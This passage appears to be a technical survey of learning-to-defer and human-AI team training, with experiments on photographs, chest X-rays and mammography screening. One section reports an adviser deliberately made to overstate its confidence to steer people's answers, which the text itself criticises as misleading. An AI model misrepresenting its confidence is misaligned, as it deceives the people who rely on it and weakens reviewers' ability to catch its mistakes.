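However, the loss is consistent only when α is 1. Suppose the model's best answer is right 70% of the time and the reviewer is right 60% of the time, whatever the true answer is. The model should keep the case. But with α at 0.5, the weight on its best answer falls to 0.7 × (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.49. This is less than the 0.6 on deferral, so the case goes to the reviewer, who is less accurate.

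Even so, a loss that isn't consistent can produce a more accurate team. Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 versions of the two-group problem with linear models. With α at 0, the team was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one whose classifier was trained separately, and about as accurate as one built with knowledge of the groups. With α at 0.5 or 1, it did no better than the team with the separately trained classifier. Consistency assumes that training can choose any functions, but complementary training matters most when a simple model limits that choice.

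### Photographs and chest X-rays

Mozannar and Sontag's first large test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The simulated reviewer was perfect on the first k classes and guessed at random on the rest. The network alone classified 90.5% of images correctly. They had deliberately weakened it, since a well-tuned version reaches 96.2%. The main method they compared against trains one network on the task and a second to predict whether the reviewer will be right, then uses the answer from whichever side has the higher confidence.

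| Classes the reviewer knows | Reviewer alone (expected) | Comparing confidences | Joint training, α = 1 | Joint training, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 55% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| 8 | 82% | 97.4% | 97.3% | 98.3% |

Most of the improvement over the network alone came from adding a router, and joint training typically added about one more point. The tested version of Madras and colleagues' method almost never deferred unless the reviewer knew at least eight classes, because its classifier had memorised the training images. The classifier's training loss fell to nearly zero while the reviewer's stayed the same, so the router learned to select the classifier everywhere.

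The advantage of joint training grew when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a reviewer who knew five classes, the jointly trained team was right on 70.1% of images, against 62.3% for comparing confidences. Better routing explains at least part of the gap. The jointly trained network kept 36% of the images and was right on 72% of those, while the other network kept 73% and was right on only 59% of them.

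The chest X-ray test used CheXpert, a dataset of over 224,000 images, and five findings such as an enlarged heart. The radiologist was again simulated, with one accuracy on images that showed a support device and another on the rest. When the radiologist was right on 100% of images with a device and 70% of the others, the team's best AUC was 0.016 to 0.043 higher with joint training than with comparing confidences, depending on the finding. When the radiologist was right on 70% of both kinds, the gain was at most 0.010, probably because a reviewer without a blind spot leaves little to adapt to. But a device on an X-ray is an unusually easy cue for a router, and real radiologists' blind spots may be much harder to detect.

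### Underfitting: when deferral weakens the classifier

Developers may also penalize every deferral by an amount c, as Wilder and colleagues did. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) showed that with this penalty, existing losses can cause underfitting, where a classifier fails to learn even the patterns in its training data.

This happens in the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, which weights each option by how far its penalty falls below the largest penalty. If the reviewer is wrong, deferring has the largest penalty, 1 + c. A wrong class has a penalty of 1, so its weight is c, and the true class has a weight of 1 + c. With 100 classes and a charge c of 0.1, the true class has a weight of 1.1, while the 99 wrong classes have 9.9 between them, so nine tenths of the training weight supports wrong answers. The loss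 remains consistent because the true class still has the largest single weight, but with limited data the network may not identify it reliably. This problem arises when the reviewer is wrong, which is when the team needs the model.

Narasimhan and colleagues address this by correcting the deferral rule after training. *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the loss to remove the unwanted weights while keeping it consistent.

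*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither remedy is enough when the router can choose among several reviewers. Each reviewer has a separate "defer" option, and the loss rewards deferring to every reviewer who was right. With twenty reviewers who are each right 75% of the time, the deferral options have an average total weight of 15, against 1 for all the classes together. The classifier therefore underfits even when the loss includes no penalty for deferring.

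In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the team included simulated specialists in different dog breeds. The team's error rate rose from 42.7% with four specialists to 48.0% with twenty, although more specialists should only help an ideal router. The proposed solution, PiCCE, rewards only one reviewer per case, the one the network already scores highest among those who were right. With PiCCE, the error rate fell slightly as specialists joined, from 42.1% to 41.3%. On MiceBone, a dataset with eight real annotators, PiCCE cut the team's error rate from 16.7% to 13.4%.

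### Probabilities above 100%

A hospital may want to know how likely the reviewer is to be right, as well as where to send the case. In theory, it can calculate this from the deferral share, p(defer). If the reviewer is right with probability a, then p(defer) should equal a / (1 + a), so a = p(defer) / (1 − p(defer)). This gives a valid probability only if p(defer) is at most one half, but the softmax allows higher values, such as 0.6, which would give a = 1.5.

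In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found such impossible estimates of the reviewer's accuracy for 39.4% of test images in a CIFAR-10 experiment. Even when capped at 100%, the estimates differed from the reviewer's actual accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average.

Their one-vs-all loss replaces the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this pneumonia?", "Is this a healthy lung?" and "Will the reviewer be right?" for an X-ray. Each question has its own probability between 0 and 1, so the last one directly estimates the reviewer's chance of being right. The average gap fell to 3.0 points. The loss is also consistent, and team accuracy was similar or better across tasks that included diagnosing skin lesions. However, the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

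One-vs-all did not fix underfitting. In the dog-breed test, its error rate rose from 45.8% with four specialists to 66.6% with twenty, and PiCCE reduced the twenty-specialist error to 42.3%. Researchers are still looking for a better design. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) describes a later softmax that treats deferral differently from the other classes to avoid invalid probabilities. The paper itself proposes dropping the extra deferral class.

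### Why even straight lines are hard

Simple models are attractive for learning to defer because the training data must contain both the ground truth and the reviewer's answer, which makes it expensive to collect. Developers often take a network trained on other data and adjust only its last layer, which is a linear model. If a straight line can separate two classes perfectly, standard methods find one quickly.

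Adding a reviewer makes this problem far harder. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) proves that even when some linear classifier and linear router together make no mistakes on a task, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a pair that does noticeably better than coin-flipping. The proof assumes that NP ≠ RP, which most complexity theorists believe.

The proof uses a reviewer who always answers "no". The team then answers "yes" only if the router keeps the case and the classifier outputs "yes", so the "yes" cases are those on the correct side of both the router's line and the classifier's line. Finding two such lines from examples is known to be hard. This is a worst-case result, and many real tasks may be easier.

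For moderately sized datasets, Mozannar and colleagues use an integer program to search exactly for the best pair of linear classifier and router. For each training case, r is 1 if the router passes the case to the human, and t is 1 if the classifier gets it wrong. The classifier's mistake counts only if t is 1 and r is 0, which can be written as (1 − r) · t. Multiplying two unknowns is awkward for a solver, but because both are 0 or 1, the product equals the larger of 0 and t − r, which linear constraints can express. Commercial software can then search for the pair that gives the fewest team mistakes.

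This approach also makes it easy to limit the reviewer's workload. If the reviewer has time for at most 20% of cases, we can add a constraint that keeps the average of r at or below 0.2 during training. A simpler method, which Mozannar and Sontag used for the chest X-rays, applies the limit after training. It ranks cases by how far the deferral score exceeds the best class score, then sends the top-ranked cases to the reviewer until the quota is full. When time is short, the reviewer should see the cases where they have the biggest advantage over the model, even if that leaves the model some cases where the reviewer would do slightly better.

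### A guarantee for limited models

Mozannar and colleagues also looked for a loss that works with larger datasets and neural networks. They wanted it to be realizable-consistent: if some pair within the permitted family of models makes no mistakes, minimising the loss must find such a pair. Mozannar and Sontag's loss fails this test because it penalises the classifier for not fitting cases that the team already defers. The new loss is

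−2 · log( p(y) + 1{h = y} · p(defer) )

When the reviewer is right, increasing the share for deferral reduces this loss as much as increasing the share for the true answer. The loss therefore does not penalize the classifier for deferring in these cases.

This is the formula that Wilder and colleagues had used with the logarithmic loss, apart from the factor of 2 and the missing query cost. Here p(defer) is their q, and p(y) is (1 − q) times the model's probability for the true answer. The hardness result still applies to the new loss, because training can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. In simulations where no perfect pair existed, the lowest possible error rate was 7.5%. The integer program reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the best of the older methods 21.4%.

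They could not establish whether the loss was also consistent in the original sense, and left open whether any loss could have both properties. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) presented a family of losses that have both in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*.

A classifier trained this way may perform very poorly on the cases it normally defers, as Model B does on routine cases. Mozannar and colleagues therefore mix in some ordinary cross-entropy loss on all cases, which loses the guarantee but helps complex networks learn from limited data.

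Mozannar and colleagues compared the methods on nine tasks with answers from real people, including two findings on chest X-rays. Averaged over the nine, team accuracy was 86.5% with the new loss (including the added cross-entropy), 86.2% with comparing confidences, 86.1% with one-vs-all and 85.4% with Mozannar and Sontag's loss. A simple confidence threshold, which uses no information about the reviewer's strengths, reached 86.6%. The new loss beat the threshold on one of the X-ray findings, by 91.3% to 89.9%, but on this evidence complementary training adds little in many ordinary tasks. One likely reason is that several of the classifiers were built on strong pre-trained networks. Another may be that real people's mistakes are harder to predict than those of a simulated reviewer who fails on whole classes. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the comparison of confidences first.

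### Joint training or training in stages?

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, worked out how much joint training can gain over training in stages, which Wilder and colleagues called "fixed". Their answer depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family can split into two classes in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is 3.

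If the classifiers have VC dimension d, there is always some task and some reviewer for which staged training makes at least 1/(d + 1) more errors per case than joint training. That minimum is 10 percentage points when d is 9 and 1 point when d is 99. For suitably chosen families, the gap is never larger than the router's VC dimension divided by the classifier's, so joint training helps little when the classifier is much more flexible than the router. In a test on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank as Charusaie and colleagues enlarged the classifier, just as the gains on lymph-node slides and galaxies had mostly shrunk with larger networks.

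Staged training can also outperform joint training when the reviewer has answered only a small part of the data. Its classifier can learn from every case with a ground-truth label, since only the router needs the reviewer's answers. Plain joint training has to discard the cases the reviewer didn't answer. On CIFAR-10, staged training was more accurate when few images had a reviewer's answer, even if the joint method was first pretrained on the other images.

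Mozannar and Sontag get around this by filling in the missing answers. They simulated a typical annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time, by drawing from real labels given by about fifty crowd workers per image. Only 5,000 training images included the annotator's answer, and another 50,000 had just the ground truth. They trained a network on the 5,000 to predict whether the annotator would be wrong, applied it to the 50,000, and then trained the team on both sets. A yes-or-no prediction is enough because their loss doesn't depend on which wrong answer a reviewer gives.

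The resulting team was right on 96.3% of images. A team that compared confidences instead was right on 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone. But the first team sent 48% of the images to the annotator and the second only 21%, so the extra accuracy took more than twice as much human work.

Developers can also choose which cases to show the reviewer. Charusaie and colleagues' algorithm keeps a list of all the patterns of reviewer error that fit the answers so far, and shows the reviewer only cases on which those patterns disagree. Suppose a radiologist misses every tumour below a certain size and finds every larger one. After they miss a 4 mm tumour and find a 12 mm one, the algorithm shows them only sizes in between. Once it has identified the pattern, it can predict the reviewer's errors on all the other cases and train the classifier and router on those predictions.

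This algorithm can greatly reduce the number of answers needed from the reviewer. Cutting the team's error rate from 10% to 1% only about doubles the number it needs, while the theoretical requirement for randomly chosen cases grows about 200-fold. The proof assumes that a perfect classifier and router exist and that the reviewer's mistakes follow a fixed pattern, so they never get a case right one day and wrong the next. Real reviewers are less consistent, as with the pathologists who estimated tumour cells by eye, and asking repeatedly about the same kind of case would offset some of the reduction.

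## Advice that a person may override: training for the reviewer's response

When a model only gives advice, the reviewer decides whether to follow it, and developers can influence that decision only through the advice. To train the model for team accuracy, developers need to predict when the reviewer will follow its advice. Researchers have modeled the reviewer in several ways, from someone perfectly rational to someone who stops listening to a model that contradicts them too often.

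### Accept or solve

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) considers a reviewer who sees the model's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer unchecked or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct decision is worth 1, a mistake is worth −β, and solving the case alone subtracts λ for time and effort.

| | Decision correct | Decision wrong |
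|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let p be the model's confidence and a the reviewer's accuracy when solving, which Bansal and colleagues assume is the same on every case. If the reviewer takes p at face value, accepting is worth p − (1 − p)β on average, and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. A rational reviewer therefore accepts when

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

In the main experiments, the reviewer is always right (a = 1), solving a case subtracts 0.5 from utility, and a mistake subtracts 1. With these values, the reviewer accepts any answer in which the model has at least 75% confidence, and solving a case always gives a net utility of 0.5.

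Because solving a problem takes effort, a reviewer should sometimes accept an answer that is less likely to be right than their own. With β = 1 and λ = 0.2, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time should accept an answer that is only 80% likely to be right. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Thinking Pays Off* that people can over-rely on a model without any error of reasoning, because checking isn't worth the effort.

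Holstein and colleagues tested the accept-or-solve choice on 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants on ordinary pay accepted the model's answer on 73% of the images where the model was stronger than people, and on 22% of those where people were stronger. A second group earned a bonus for solving images correctly when the model's confidence was low. This group was 57.3% accurate on the images where people were stronger, compared with 49.9% for the group on ordinary pay. With a bonus on every image, participants often chose to solve an image but then submitted the model's answer, and overall accuracy was slightly lower than with no bonus.

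### Why log-loss can be the wrong objective

The expected team utility on a case is

(1 + β) · m(y) − β if the reviewer accepts, and (1 + β) · a − β − λ if the reviewer solves

where m(y) is the probability the model gives to the true answer. The second expression doesn't contain the model at all. Once the reviewer has decided to solve a case, it makes no difference how good the model's answer was.

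Log-loss, which most developers use, does not reflect this. If training raises the probability of the true answer from 0.50 to 0.70, log-loss falls by 0.34, but the team's utility stays at 0.5 because the reviewer solves the case either way. Raising the probability from 0.70 to 0.90 reduces log-loss by only 0.25, yet utility rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because the reviewer can now accept the model's answer. Developers should therefore let a model with limited capacity be less accurate on cases it will be unsure about anyway, if that makes it accurate and confident on more of the others.

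This differs from how the model complements the reviewer in Wilder and colleagues' work. A reviewer who is equally accurate on all cases has no blind spots, so the model mainly saves them effort.

The flat stretch in the utility also makes training difficult. A network with random starting values is unsure about nearly everything, so small changes to it don't affect the utility, and training has no gradient to follow. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by starting from a model already trained with log-loss.

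### How large were the gains?

Bansal and colleagues tested the method on two synthetic datasets and four real ones: two on credit risk, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital. The table shows the results for linear models on the real datasets. "Realised utility" (which they call empirical utility) adds up the payoffs of the actual decisions, whereas expected utility is calculated from the model's predicted probabilities.

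| Dataset | Accuracy with log-loss | Change in accuracy | Expected utility | Realised utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 72.9% | −24.7 points | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German credit | 75.4% | −1.5 points | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% | −17.0 points | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Hospital deaths | 88.1% | −0.4 points | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

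Expected utility rose on three of the four, but realised utility fell on all of them. Realised utility also fell on all four when the model was a small neural network. The two measures can diverge because expected utility rises with the model's confidence. An accepted right answer counts for 0.60 at 80% confidence and 0.98 at 99%, but the reviewer gets the same right answer in both cases.

On the FICO data, the retrained model had low confidence on every applicant, so the reviewer solved every case alone and realised utility was 0.500, the same as with no model. The original model had raised realised utility above that level, and retraining removed the gain. After retraining, utility on the reoffending data was also 0.500. Realised utility improved clearly only on a synthetic dataset built to illustrate the idea, from 0.593 to 0.654.

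Bansal and colleagues tested whether poor optimisation caused the mismatch by cutting each real dataset down to two features and searching exhaustively for the best linear model. The mismatch remained. When they searched directly for the model with the highest realised utility, realised utility improved on two of the four real datasets, by at most 0.007.

The expected gain depended heavily on the reviewer's accuracy and the penalty for a mistake. For predictions of hospital deaths, it nearly doubled, from 0.066 to 0.127, when the reviewer was right 80% of the time instead of always. It disappeared when the penalty was 5 instead of 1, because the reviewer then accepted only answers with at least 92% confidence.

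No people took part in these experiments, and both measures used the same simulated reviewer. Strong assumptions about human behaviour therefore can't explain why the realised gains failed to appear, although *Give Weight to Human Reactions* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2023) suggests they do. The argument that accuracy can be the wrong target still holds, but on real data this loss did little to support it.

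### Weighting cases by the reviewer's confidence

People tend to take advice when they are unsure of their own answer. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024) built a training method on this tendency in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*. They assume that a reviewer follows the model when the reviewer's confidence in their own answer, C, is at or below a threshold, and ignores the model otherwise.

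The model's error on a case then matters only if the reviewer follows the advice. Each training case should therefore be weighted by the probability that the reviewer's threshold is above their confidence, C. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that weight is 1 − C. A case on which reviewers are 90% confident gets a weight of 0.1, and one on which they are 40% confident gets 0.6. The rest of the training stays the same, so this is much simpler than training a model and a router jointly.

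The weights depend on the reviewer's confidence rather than accuracy because a confident reviewer will ignore the advice even when wrong. In simulations with poorly calibrated reviewers, weighting by confidence produced better teams than weighting by accuracy. This is a drawback for oversight, because the method gives little weight to cases where reviewers are wrong without knowing it.

Real people do not follow the threshold strictly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 occasions when a participant's first answer differed from the model's. Participants switched to the model's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was at the lowest of five levels, and 36% of the time when it was at the highest. If other reviewers behave this way, cases they feel sure about deserve considerably more weight than 1 − C gives them.

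Mahmood and colleagues also ran an experiment with real participants. They had people sort photographs into five kinds of everyday object, which people find easy, and five dog breeds, which they find hard. In a pilot study, 206 people classified 500 of the training images. The researchers used the level of agreement among these people as a stand-in for confidence, rather than asking how confident they were, and trained a network to predict it for the remaining images. People can agree on a wrong answer, however. In the main experiment, 130 participants classified 18 images each with advice from either a standard model or one trained with the weights.

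| Images | People alone (pilot) | Standard model alone | Weighted model alone | People with standard model | People with weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The weighted model was six points less accurate than the standard one, yet people were seven points more accurate with it. It gave wrong advice on more than a third of the objects, and participants mostly recognized that advice as wrong. They still ignored much of its useful advice on the dogs, where the model alone would have been seven points more accurate than the team.

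The standard model alone scored 73%, so the better team was only two points ahead of it. Mahmood and colleagues also stopped training both models early, at around 65% accuracy, because a fully trained network would have left people with little to contribute. The experiment is the best evidence that a less accurate model can be the better adviser, but it doesn't show that anyone should use one when a far more accurate model is available.

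### Fewer misses or fewer false alarms

A simpler way to fit a model to its reviewers is to change which kind of error it makes. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* with 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online project for Alzheimer's research. Volunteers watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled.

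Without help, the participants recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. They then worked with one of three simulated assistants, each right on 75% of videos. The first was balanced, with equal accuracy on flowing and stalled vessels. The second made few false alarms (95% specificity, 55% sensitivity), and the third missed few stalls (55% specificity, 95% sensitivity).

The benefit depended on the participants' skill. Weak participants improved from 51% to 67% on average and strong ones stayed at 88%, with no significant difference between the assistants in either group. In the middle group, those whose assistant missed few stalls improved from 70% to 80%. Those with the other two assistants gained about four points, which was not statistically significant.

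The assistant that missed few stalls suited people who were already good at recognising flowing vessels, because they could reject its false alarms. Across all skill levels, participants who had it found 72% of stalls, up from 59%, without becoming worse at recognising flowing vessels. This improvement apparently did not depend on understanding the assistant, since most participants thought it made both kinds of error equally often, whichever version they had. LYNA's false alarms on lymph-node slides also did little harm because reviewers could reject them.

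Only eight people in the middle group had this assistant, and across all 58 participants the three versions did not differ significantly. A weak reviewer may need a different assistant from a good one, but this study is too small to show which assistant suits which reviewer.

### Changing the advice rather than the answer

Developers can also change how the model presents its answers without changing the answers themselves. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, collected thousands of responses to advice that was right about 80% of the time. The advice, which stood in for an AI's, was the average answer of earlier participants. After seeing it, people were right only 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the task. Such under-reliance seems to be common. A systematic review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found it to be more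 frequent than over-reliance.

Vodrahalli and colleagues trained one network to predict whether a person would change their answer and another to predict by how much. They then used both networks to find how to distort the adviser's stated confidence so that people's final answers would improve the most. The resulting adviser overstated its confidence, and it improved people's performance in tests with hundreds of participants.

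They concede that this can mislead users and say the method isn't suitable for practical use. It would be a particularly bad idea where the reviewer's job is to catch the model's mistakes, because it makes doubtful answers look safer than they are.

In McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, an algorithm can stay silent instead of recommending yes or no. Its advice changes a decision only if it differs from what the person would have done and the person complies. In an online experiment with 25 hypothetical hiring decisions per participant, the algorithm that led to the best decisions was designed on the assumption that people comply only when they are uncertain. Participants who had its advice did better than both unaided participants and the best algorithm working alone.

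McLaughlin and Spiess also point to a difficulty for every method that predicts the reviewer's response. How people treat a recommendation depends on the whole pattern of recommendations. A manager who sees "hire" next to every applicant will soon stop paying attention to the recommendation. Data on how people responded to the old model may therefore be a poor guide to how they will respond to one retrained to contradict them more often.

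### The objection from trust

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* argues that this difficulty counts against complementary training, because reviewers who see a model get easy cases wrong may stop taking its advice on hard ones.

The paper puts this into a formula. When reviewers are confident, they keep their own answer. When they are not, they follow the model with probability r, where

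r = 1 − (share of the confident cases on which the model disagrees with the reviewer)

If the reviewer in the thousand-case example is confident on the 800 routine cases and errors are independent, Model B, the specialist, would disagree with the reviewer on about 21% of routine cases and Model A on about 6%. Under the formula, the reviewer would therefore follow B on 79% of subtle cases and A on 94%.

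| Adviser | Subtle cases right if always followed (of 200) | Subtle cases right with trust loss | Team accuracy with trust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 150 | 148 | 93.2% |
| Model B | 180 | 167 | 95.1% |

The team with B makes 13 fewer correct decisions because of lost trust, but it still beats the team with A. B would lose its advantage only if it disagreed with the reviewer on more than half of the routine cases. The formula is an assumption, loosely based on studies which found that people judge a model by how often it agrees with them when they feel confident. In practice, trust might well fall faster than the formula predicts.

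The paper also proves, for logistic regression, that when agreement conflicts with accuracy on the doubtful cases, each equal gain in agreement reduces that accuracy by more than the last. As the model approaches the highest agreement it can reach, further steps add almost nothing to agreement but keep reducing accuracy on those cases.

The two goals concern different cases, so a sufficiently flexible model could agree with the reviewer on one set and correct them on the other. The conclusion that one model cannot do both is therefore too strong. The goals conflict only when the model is too simple to treat the two sets differently, which is the same condition under which complementary training helps. In the paper's simulation of college admissions, for example, test scores matter more for one group of applicants and grades for the other. The single linear model has to compromise because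 it isn't given an applicant's group, while the two-model system is.

### Two models and a switch

The proposed remedy uses two models. The aligned model is trained to reproduce the reviewers' own answers, mainly on cases where they are confident, and the complementary model is trained to predict the ground truth, mainly on cases where they are not. For each new case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't need a measure of the reviewer's confidence in that case.

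The paper proves that this rule is nearly as good as switching with full knowledge of the reviewer's confidence. The proof requires both models to be well calibrated, and the aligned model to be more confident than the other whenever the reviewer is confident. The second condition assumes much of what the rule is supposed to achieve.

The test used the same collection of objects and dogs as Mahmood and colleagues' experiment, but with simulated people. Their answers and confidence came from the pilot data, and their trust followed the formula.

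| Adviser | Adviser alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team, including trust | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, switching with knowledge of the reviewer's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Two models, the more confident one advises | 82.6% | 75.1% |

With the pair's advice, the team was six points more accurate than with the standard model's and four points more accurate than with the best single model's. But the pair's advice was right far more often than the other models', so the gain may have had little to do with preserving trust. A fair comparison would have included two ordinary networks combined in the same way. The pair alone was 7.5 points more accurate than the team, so on these numbers it would be best to leave the reviewer out.

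The experiments with real people support the trust objection less than the simulation does. Participants did seven points better with Mahmood and colleagues' weighted model than with the standard one, while the simulation gives a comparable model an advantage of less than one point. This comparison is rough because the two complementary models were not identical. In Inkpen and colleagues' study, the assistant that missed few stalls was wrong on 45% of flowing vessels, where the participants were strong. Participants still accepted its help on stalls, even though they had practiced with it on 40 videos and seen the right answer after each one.

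However, eighteen photographs or eighty videos may be too few for people to lose trust in an assistant. Six of Inkpen and colleagues' participants said they had ignored their assistant, and four of those did worse than they had without it. One wrote, "After several movies I stopped paying attention to assistant's opinion." Someone who reads scans with a model for months has much more time to start ignoring it.

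Because an aligned model learns from the reviewers' answers, it also repeats their confident mistakes, a risk the formula leaves out. This does no harm in the simulation, where confident reviewers ignore advice, but real reviewers sometimes change their minds even when they feel sure. Ten of the Stall Catchers volunteers said they used the assistant to check their answers or looked again when it disagreed. An adviser trained to agree with them would have given them no reason to look again.

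## Breast cancer screening: from simulated deferral to trials

Some of the largest studies of radiologists working with models come from breast cancer screening. Screening programmes take X-ray images (mammograms) of women without symptoms, and radiologists recall those whose images look suspicious for further tests. About six in every 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer, so radiologists mostly read mammograms of healthy women. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a meeting or a third reader settles the doubtful ones. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads alone. Cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening are called interval cancers.

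### Marks on the mammogram

The first commercial tools were designed to catch what radiologists overlook. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots in the image so that the radiologist looks at them again. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved a CAD system for mammography in 1998 and that screening misses 10–30% of cancers.

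In a 2003 experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without CAD. Thirty-one came from women who later had an interval cancer, which earlier readers had missed. The radiologists identified 42.1% of these cancers with CAD and 32.2% without it. But they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women with CAD, compared with 16.9% without it, and all 19 recalled more women with CAD than without it.

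A quarter of the women in that test had cancer, a far higher share than in a screening programme. Among 5,000 women screened, a seven-point rise in false alarms would mean recalling about 350 more healthy women. If two women per 1,000 have an interval cancer, a ten-point rise in detecting those cancers would find one more among the 5,000. Radiologists may recall women more readily in a test than at work, but the number of extra recalls for each extra cancer found would have to be far lower to be acceptable.

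The CAD tool marked something on 73 of the 89 healthy women's mammograms, so radiologists had to dismiss most of its marks. Like the earlier readers, it often missed opacities. These made up 41 of the 43 abnormalities visible at the cancer sites, and it marked only 16 of them. It marked both clusters of calcifications, but these were a small part of what the readers had missed.

The benefit of computer-aided detection (CAD) disappeared in everyday use. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* cites a study of 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009, in which sensitivity was 85.3% and specificity 91.6% with CAD, compared with 87.3% and 91.4% without it.

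### Letting the model settle only the clear cases

CAD left every decision to the radiologist and added marks to most of them. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed decision referral, which uses the model's answer only when its confidence is high. The model gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and two thresholds divide the scores into three ranges:

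1. Below the lower threshold, the examination counts as normal.
2. Between the thresholds, the radiologist decides without seeing the model's answer.
3. Above the upper threshold, the radiologist also reads first, with the model as a safety net.

In the main setting, 97% of cancers score above the lower threshold and 98% of healthy women score below the upper one. Leibig and colleagues chose this pair on separate data because it raised the radiologists' sensitivity the most without reducing their specificity. They then simulated the arrangement on past examinations from two German sites whose data had not been used to train the model, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations.

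| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly triaged as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, more triage and fewer alerts | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, less triage and more alerts | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model alone was 2.6 points less sensitive and 2.0 points less specific than a radiologist. When it referred low-confidence examinations to the radiologist, the two together were 2.6 points more sensitive and 1.0 point more specific than the radiologist alone (calculated before rounding), and the model decided 63% of the examinations itself. Referral helped because the model's errors were concentrated where its confidence was low. Its AUC was 0.951 on all examinations and 0.982 on those it decided. This gain did not require training the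 model to be strong where radiologists were weak, because the thresholds kept its least reliable answers out of the team's decisions.

The simulation assumes that the radiologist accepts every alert and every "normal" result, whether right or wrong. It also leaves out interval cancers. Every cancer in the data had been found by at least one of the two original readers, so a radiologist's sensitivity of 87.2% is measured against the cancers the pair found between them. The gain in sensitivity therefore consists of cancers that one reader missed and the other caught. These data cannot show whether the model would find cancers that both readers miss. Vara, the company that makes the model, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

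### CoDoC: learning when to defer

Leibig and colleagues searched directly for good thresholds. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that instead estimates for each possible score whether the model or the clinician does better. CoDoC was developed mainly at Google and DeepMind, and the work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. The system leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and needs only the model's score, the clinician's answer and the ground truth for each past case.

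Suppose the model's score, z, is high enough for it to answer "cancer". Deferring changes the outcome only if the clinician would say "normal". That helps if the woman is healthy and harms her if she has cancer. CoDoC therefore defers when

(1 − λ) · P(z, clinician says normal | healthy) > λ · P(z, clinician says normal | cancer)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on sensitivity. For example, take a range of scores just above the model's cut-off that contains 4% of healthy women and 5% of women with cancer. Clinicians correctly cleared 90% of those healthy women but also cleared 40% of those with cancer. Deferring would then add 3.6 points of specificity and subtract 2 points of sensitivity. With λ at 0.5, deferring is worthwhile (1.8 against 1.0). With λ at 0.8, it is not (0.72 against 1.6). Below the cut-off, the calculation weighs the extra cancers that clinicians would find against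 their extra false alarms.

When the data include few past cancers, many pairs of thresholds fit equally well, and a direct search gives no good basis for choosing among them. CoDoC first smooths the estimated score distributions, which gives a single answer. The smoothing made little difference with large datasets but helped on a small American one.

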